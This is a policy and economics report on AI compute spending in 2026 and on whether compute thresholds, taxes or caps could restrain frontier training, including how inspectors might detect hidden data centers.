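In October Microsoft lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, while other cloud companies were raising theirs. Outside suppliers of GPU capacity were late and some contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), though such a delay can easily look like a loss of confidence. Hood said Microsoft still had more demand than supply, and she expected spending to speed up once the delayed capacity arrived. The cut delayed about 3 percent of the year's planned spending by a few months.

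Late construction has hurt other companies too. IREN, a former Bitcoin miner that supplies computing to Microsoft, pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Because the power supply for its New Mexico campus was late, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from a contract. 董静 reports that lenders to the $18 billion project believe Oracle must still pay its rent, but that the notice has made banks read their contracts more carefully.

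| Company | What changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Told investors to expect $600 billion of compute spending through 2030 | Lower expected revenue, and a shorter period |
| Oracle, autumn 2026 | Tried to delay its obligations in New Mexico | Late power supply |
| Nebius, October 2026 | Dropped a plan to sell high-yield bonds | Dearer money, though it borrowed elsewhere |
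| Microsoft, October 2026 | Spent $5 billion less in 2026 than planned | Late deliveries from suppliers |
| IREN, November 2026 | Moved a revenue target into 2027 | Probably late construction |

Nebius, another neocloud, is the only company in the table whose change looks like a response to lenders. It explored selling bonds in September and dropped the idea in October, but that same month it arranged a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup, secured by its assets. Reuters did not report that Nebius cancelled any projects as a result. 董静 likewise found that no major deal had been withdrawn, and quoted a bond investor, Connor Minnaar, who thought many companies cared more about opening quickly than about borrowing costs.

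The three causes are harder to separate than the table suggests. Lenders set rates partly by guessing how likely the borrower is to fail, so doubts about future revenue first appear as higher interest rates. Rising government bond yields make borrowing more expensive for everyone, but they cannot explain why CoreWeave's yield rose by more than six percentage points while the spread on strong industrial companies rose by a fifth of a point. Most of CoreWeave's increase reflects investors' doubts about the company and its customers.

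Delays attributed to construction can also be caused by a shortage of money. Microsoft's late suppliers are the kind of company that struggles most to borrow, and a neocloud that cannot pay a deposit for transformers or chips will deliver late. The contracts that slipped in October must have been signed well before the autumn, so the credit squeeze probably did not cause those delays. If the squeeze continues, its effects may appear in the hyperscalers' 2027 accounts.

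Companies that build data centers for AI developers are at risk if those developers can't raise money. The credit rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to one level above junk, a grade many investors are not allowed to buy, because its data centers need so much money up front. S&P warned that demand could reverse if the leading AI developers failed to raise outside money, according to The Stack. As long as OpenAI and Anthropic can raise what they need from shareholders, the companies that supply their data centers can borrow. If those shareholders lost interest, the suppliers would face higher borrowing costs and lower expected revenue at the same time.

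### Railways and telecoms

Earlier building booms ended when investors stopped believing in the returns, though construction usually continued for a while afterward. In 1846, at the height of Britain's railway mania, Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line. Share prices had begun to fall the previous autumn, but construction spending kept rising until 1847 because companies had already signed contracts and could require shareholders to pay the balance owed on their shares. Companies never started building about a third of the approved lines.

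American railway building fell more suddenly. In September 1873 Jay Cooke's bank failed because it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific, a line through thinly settled country with few customers. Companies laid more than 7,000 miles of track in 1871 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875. The immediate cause of the decline was a shortage of credit, but buyers had refused the bonds partly because they doubted the railway would earn enough to repay them.

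The telecoms boom of the late 1990s better separates the effect of borrowing costs from that of demand. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fiber, relying on a popular claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. By 2001 there was far more fiber than anyone needed, and prices collapsed. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent that year, but American telecoms companies still reduced their capital expenditure by about half between 2000 and 2003 because they no longer had customers for new fiber.

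The main problem for telecoms companies in 2001 was unused capacity, whereas AI capacity in 2026 is sold out. CoreWeave and Nebius both told investors in November that they could not meet customers' demand for compute. But telecoms companies also looked short of capacity until shortly before the crash, and some of the demand for AI compute comes from developers spending investors' money rather than revenue.

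A bust would also leave less of lasting value than the fiber buildout did. Fiber laid in 1999 was still carrying traffic twenty years later, and newer companies bought it cheaply. An AI chip loses more than a quarter of its value in its first year, so chips that stood idle for three years would be worth little. Chip owners would therefore rent them out at almost any price above the cost of power, and for a while developers that still had money could train on them very cheaply.

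## Would compute thresholds, taxes or caps restrain training?

Leading developers kept training when chips and power became more expensive and credit tightened, so a policy that works by raising the cost of compute would have to raise it a lot to restrain them. Compute thresholds, which give developers legal duties once a model's training compute passes a set amount, are already law, but complying with them costs too little to change what a large developer trains. A tax on each unit of compute, or a cap on how much anyone may use, could hold training back. However, nobody knows how high the tax would have to be, and a strict cap would work only if inspectors could find hidden chips.

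### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate such models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The EU amended the Act in July and delayed some of its other rules, but did not roll back any already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

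In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the threshold remained in state laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to the order.

| Rule | Training compute above | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
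| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Test for and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP | Report runs and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
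| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP, including later modifications | Publish a safety framework, pass a yearly outside audit | Framework and audits from 2028 |

None of the three state laws limits the size of a training run, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before its law took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

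### What the duties cost next to a run

The full cost of complying is uncertain, but the known parts are small. When the US Commerce Department drafted a rule in 2024 to carry out the executive order, it expected all the affected companies together to spend about 5,000 hours a year on reports. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, compared with roughly $225 million for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP. Testing and audits cost more than reporting, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, still expected compliance to take only a small fraction of development costs. Many developers had also begun the work voluntarily. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

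If the duties took 50 people at $500,000 each, a deliberately high estimate, they would cost $25 million a year. That is 11 percent of the cost of a training run at the American threshold, 5 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million, and 0.05 percent of OpenAI's planned compute spending in 2026. The EU's 10^25 presumption applies regardless of revenue, and a run at that threshold costs only about $22 million, so the duties could cost a small developer as much as the run.

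A developer can avoid the duties by shrinking its run to just under the threshold. In the model of a developer without rivals, with b = 0.5, suppose the most profitable run would be x times the size of the threshold. Stopping at the threshold then costs:

lost profit = cost of a run at the threshold × (√x − 1)²

A developer that wanted a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would lose only about $2 million by stopping at a threshold of 10^26. If the duties above the threshold cost $25 million, any developer that wanted a run between 10^26 and about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP would do better to stop at the threshold, so few runs would fall in that range. Runs are cheaper at the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the same duties should eliminate runs between 10^25 and about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

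There is no clear sign that developers keep training runs small to stay under compute thresholds. The estimates for Qwen3-Max and Kimi K3, 1.5 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, are both just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, a range that should be empty if developers were avoiding it. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because both developers are Chinese and the EU had no power to fine anyone when the models came out. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, is under the American threshold of 10^26, but no American law used that threshold in August 2025, and OpenAI had other reasons for a smaller run.

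LongCat 2.0's estimated training compute of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP is almost exactly at the EU threshold, but this is little evidence that its developer limited compute to avoid the threshold. In November 2023, before EU negotiators had agreed on that figure, Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 FLOP. Most estimates could also be wrong by a factor of two, so they would not show modest avoidance.

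The largest developers have little reason to avoid the thresholds. A company with one model above the threshold already has the staff and procedures to comply, so shrinking its next run would save almost nothing. But companies design around a threshold when crossing it is expensive, as Nvidia did with the H20 chip it made for China.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

A FLOP threshold would have to rise over time to track the most advanced models, but fall to track a given level of ability. Frontier training runs use about five times more compute each year, while better methods reduce the compute needed to reach any given ability.

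*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) puts the yearly gain from algorithms at 2.8-fold and from hardware at 1.4-fold. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a given ability almost fourfold each year. At those rates, matching GPT-4, whose final training run cost about $40 million, would cost about $700,000 three years later.

The same effect appears in actual models. GPT-4 was trained with twice the compute of the EU's threshold and gpt-oss-120b with half, yet gpt-oss-120b scores 14 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index. Under the EU rule, GPT-4 would therefore be presumed to pose a systemic risk, while the more capable gpt-oss-120b would not.

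The same threshold is also covering many more models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. Only a few models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts cited in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

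Some lawmakers have set thresholds in dollars as well as FLOP. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). As compute gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP, which keeps the number of regulated models down but also lets increasingly capable models fall below it.

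In Gundlach and colleagues' model, a developer with a constant budget falls furthest behind the frontier in prediction error a little over three years after that budget was at the frontier, and then the gap shrinks. Whether this matters for a compute threshold depends on whether the dangerous ability has a natural ceiling. If it has one that cheap models eventually reach, regulators might need many more developers to comply, or controls built into the chips, as Fogelson and colleagues conclude. If it has none, a threshold that rises with the frontier will keep covering the most dangerous models.

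### Compute that the thresholds miss

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, raises three problems that regular updates would not fix.

Some kinds of training improve a model much more per FLOP than others. OpenAI's o1 probably began as GPT-4o and then received additional reasoning training, likely with less than 10 percent of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the score. A law that adds the two kinds of compute together would treat both choices as equal.

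Developers also use compute that the rules leave out. A small model trained by distillation benefits from its larger teacher, but regulators usually count only the small model's own run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Generating artificial training data can also take a lot of compute, and accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this compute, but the American order did not. Neither counted the compute used to train the separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

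The last problem is that a model can become more capable after training if it is given tools, such as a web browser or a coding environment, or more time to work on each answer. Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model a much better programmer without any extra training.

Thresholds apply to one model at a time, so they also miss the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute. A developer could double its research compute without bringing any model closer to a legal threshold.

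Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the figure afterward, and it is comparable across companies. The most capable models will also probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly defends thresholds as a way to pick out models for closer examination, so that regulators can then judge the danger by testing them.

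This defense is convincing for laws that require tests and reports, because a wrong trigger wastes some effort or misses some models. It does not apply to a tax or a cap, which would act on compute directly. Developers could get around either one by using compute that the rule failed to count.

### How large a tax would have to be

No government has taxed compute to slow AI training, so estimates of the necessary rate have to come from theory. Suppose that spending on training would grow 3.5-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for frontier runs, and that hardware prices stay the same. Without a tax, compute would then grow 3.5-fold too. For a developer without rivals, the tax that keeps compute flat is:

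tax = 3.5^(1 − b) − 1

With b = 0.5, the tax is 87 percent. In the contest model, where spending does not depend on price, it is 250 percent. It is also 250 percent for a developer with a fixed budget whose investors have just raised that budget to 3.5 times its previous size.

| Model | Tax that keeps compute flat | Same, if hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper | Change in compute under an 87% tax, hardware prices unchanged |
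|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals, b = 0.8 | 28% | 37% | Down 85% |
| No rivals, b = 0.5 | 87% | 121% | None |
| No rivals, b = 0.2 | 172% | 257% | Up 60% |
| Contest or fixed budgets | 250% | 390% | Up 87% |

These rates assume that every developer in the world pays the tax on all its compute and that sellers pass it on in full. They are also enough for only one year. If spending would otherwise grow 3.5-fold again in the second year, the tax would have to reach 250 percent with b = 0.5 and 1,125 percent in the contest.

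Sellers might not pass on the whole tax. Nvidia's profit margin is so large that it could cut its prices enough to lower the cost of compute by up to a third without losing money. The 87 percent tax would then have to be about 180 percent to have the same effect. When factories are making as many chips as they can, as in 2026, sellers have good reason to cut their prices so that they still sell every chip. At first, a moderate tax would mostly move money from chipmakers to governments.

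Taxing electricity would be much less effective because power is a small share of a data center's cost. The tax would have to exceed 1,200 percent to raise the cost of compute by 87 percent.

Taxing only training would spare customers, but developers could relabel some training as serving users, because a model that writes training data for its successor runs on the same chips and does nearly the same calculations as one that answers users. A tax in one country would also leave its rivals with cheaper compute, and in the contest model those rivals would make up part of the lost training.

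### When a cap is the surer tool

A regulator that knew exactly how developers would respond could use a tax or a cap and get the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which works better when the regulator does not know. A tax fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity and leaves the cost uncertain. With straight-line approximations, the advantage of the tax is:

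σ² × (c − d) ÷ (2c²)

In this case, σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about what developers would lose by using less compute. c measures how quickly the loss from each further cut grows, and d measures how quickly the harm from each further unit of compute grows. If d is larger than c, the formula is negative and a cap is better than a tax.

In the table, compute under an 87 percent tax could fall by 85 percent or rise by 87 percent, depending on which model is right. A cap would keep compute flat in every row, but its cost to developers would be uncertain. If they could trade permits for compute, a permit might sell for anything from 28 to 250 percent of the price of the compute it allowed.

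The case for a cap is strongest if the danger rises suddenly at some scale, for instance when a model becomes able to automate AI research. If harm rises gradually, as with pollution from power plants, a tax is better, because slightly too much compute does little damage and the tax lets developers avoid very expensive cuts.

Uncertainty about where the danger starts weakens the argument for a cap. If it could start anywhere between 10^26 and 10^29 FLOP, expected harm rises gradually across that range, even though actual harm would rise suddenly. But one argument for a cap is that the discoveries that would make AI more valuable to developers would probably also make it more dangerous, so under a tax, compute would grow fastest just when growth was most harmful.

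Compute thresholds, taxes and caps do not stop algorithms from improving. If algorithmic efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can still train a model each year that would have needed 2.8 times as much compute the year before.

### Proposals to cap training

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits on training. The strictest of the four is by Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The others are *Building the Pause Button*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the essay by Anthony Aguirre that includes *How to not build AGI* (2025).

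| Proposal | Ban on runs above | License or monitoring above | Limit on computing speed | Cost of a run at the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites | About $2 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | About $22 million |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP a second | About $2.3 billion |
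| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP a second | About $2.3 billion |

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would allow twice the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known run, while a limit of 10^24 would allow only a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, because nobody knows at what scale AI becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make runs of that size more capable before any treaty takes effect. Under their proposal, developers could keep running existing models. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, which could last for decades.

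The limits on computing speed are meant to keep a developer from finishing a large training run before others can notice and respond. At a cap of 10^20 FLOP a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s, a developer needs at least 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. At 10^19, it needs more than three years.

In 2026, some proposals turned to limits that one country could adopt first. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a July letter to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments related to a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

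In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its compute that a company uses to make models more capable, rather than the size of any run. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, and the limit is 15 percent. The rest could serve customers or support safety research.

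Larsen and Dean estimate that such a limit, starting in January 2027, would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by about a year. This is consistent with a rough calculation: cutting research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, which a company whose compute grows fourfold a year makes up in a little over a year. Unlike a limit on final training runs, this one covers experiments and post-training, where most research compute goes. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, which Larsen and Dean admit is hard to define precisely.

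### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to check that known data centers follow the rules, that new chips go only to known data centers, and that there are no hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are manageable. Inspectors could live on site, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. In the worst case, they could switch a site off. New chips are traceable because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

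Hidden data centers are the hardest problem in enforcing limits on compute. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings for only about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that perhaps a million chips would still have no known owner after a thorough search.

Satellites can spot a data center above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, by its unusually large cooling equipment. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. But if a government tried to hide a site, inspectors could not fully rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s.

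The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach the compute threshold of each proposed ban if its chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed.

| Hidden site | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 46 days | 15 months | 127 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 5 days | 46 days | 13 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 11 hours | 5 days | 15 months |

A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP is much easier to enforce than one at 10^24, but it prevents much less. Enforcing the lower limit requires monitoring small clusters, so Scher and colleagues want clusters of as few as 17 H100s, worth about $500,000, to be in monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

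Enforcement gets harder as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, a ban's threshold has to drop from 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^23 within three years to keep preventing it. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could then exceed the threshold in 17 days. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to verify such a ban and notes that AI systems will probably automate much of this research, so tracking human experts would reveal less.

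### Cost, evasion and power

A strict cap would be very expensive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI abilities, end the American lead and impose losses on industry and financial markets. Developers could still use the compute they have contracted to buy to serve customers, but they would need much less of it if models stopped improving. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reject the same plan without an error of logic.

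People who otherwise favor a slowdown worry about evasion. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps two years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer advances to steal. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, and that gap depends partly on distillation, which supports their argument. The argument weakens if Chinese labs catch up, because they would no longer need to copy American models.

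Critics also fear that a cap would concentrate power. Inspectors would track researchers and chips, and two governments would decide who could train what. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Their argument holds only if superintelligence is close and someone could control it well enough to use it. If it is decades away, the agreement would create new surveillance powers to prevent a threat that was not imminent.

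### How high cost helps oversight

High cost makes frontier developers easier to supervise even when it does not slow them. Belfield argued that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, because no university, start-up or open-source group could raise the money for a frontier run. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise argues that verification would need the cooperation of only a few companies. It compares cloud providers with airlines, which check passenger lists, and banks, which check customers' identities.

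Large runs are also hard to hide. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 50,000 H100s and 50 megawatts, five times the size at which a data center is reliably visible in satellite images. Such a site needs building permits, a grid connection or its own power plant, and usually lenders, all of which leave records. The public knows about Anthropic's computing contracts largely because the company had to describe them to investors before it sold shares.

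Scarce chips also give governments a way to enforce their rules. Belfield proposed allowing only developers that accept oversight to buy large numbers of advanced chips, and barring countries without a certified system of regulation from importing them. A $1 million fine hardly matters to a company that spends billions on compute, but losing access to chips would end its frontier training.

Thresholds, taxes and caps all restrain training less as compute gets cheaper. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, a 10^26 FLOP run that costs $225 million today will cost about $60 million in 2030, and many more companies will be able to afford one. A tax on compute would slow that spread, while government chip subsidies would speed it up. Developers can also divide a run among several smaller sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of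 a developer using two gigawatts in each of five places instead of ten gigawatts in one. Sites of that size are still easy to see, but a 10^25 FLOP run divided among ten ordinary-looking buildings would not be.
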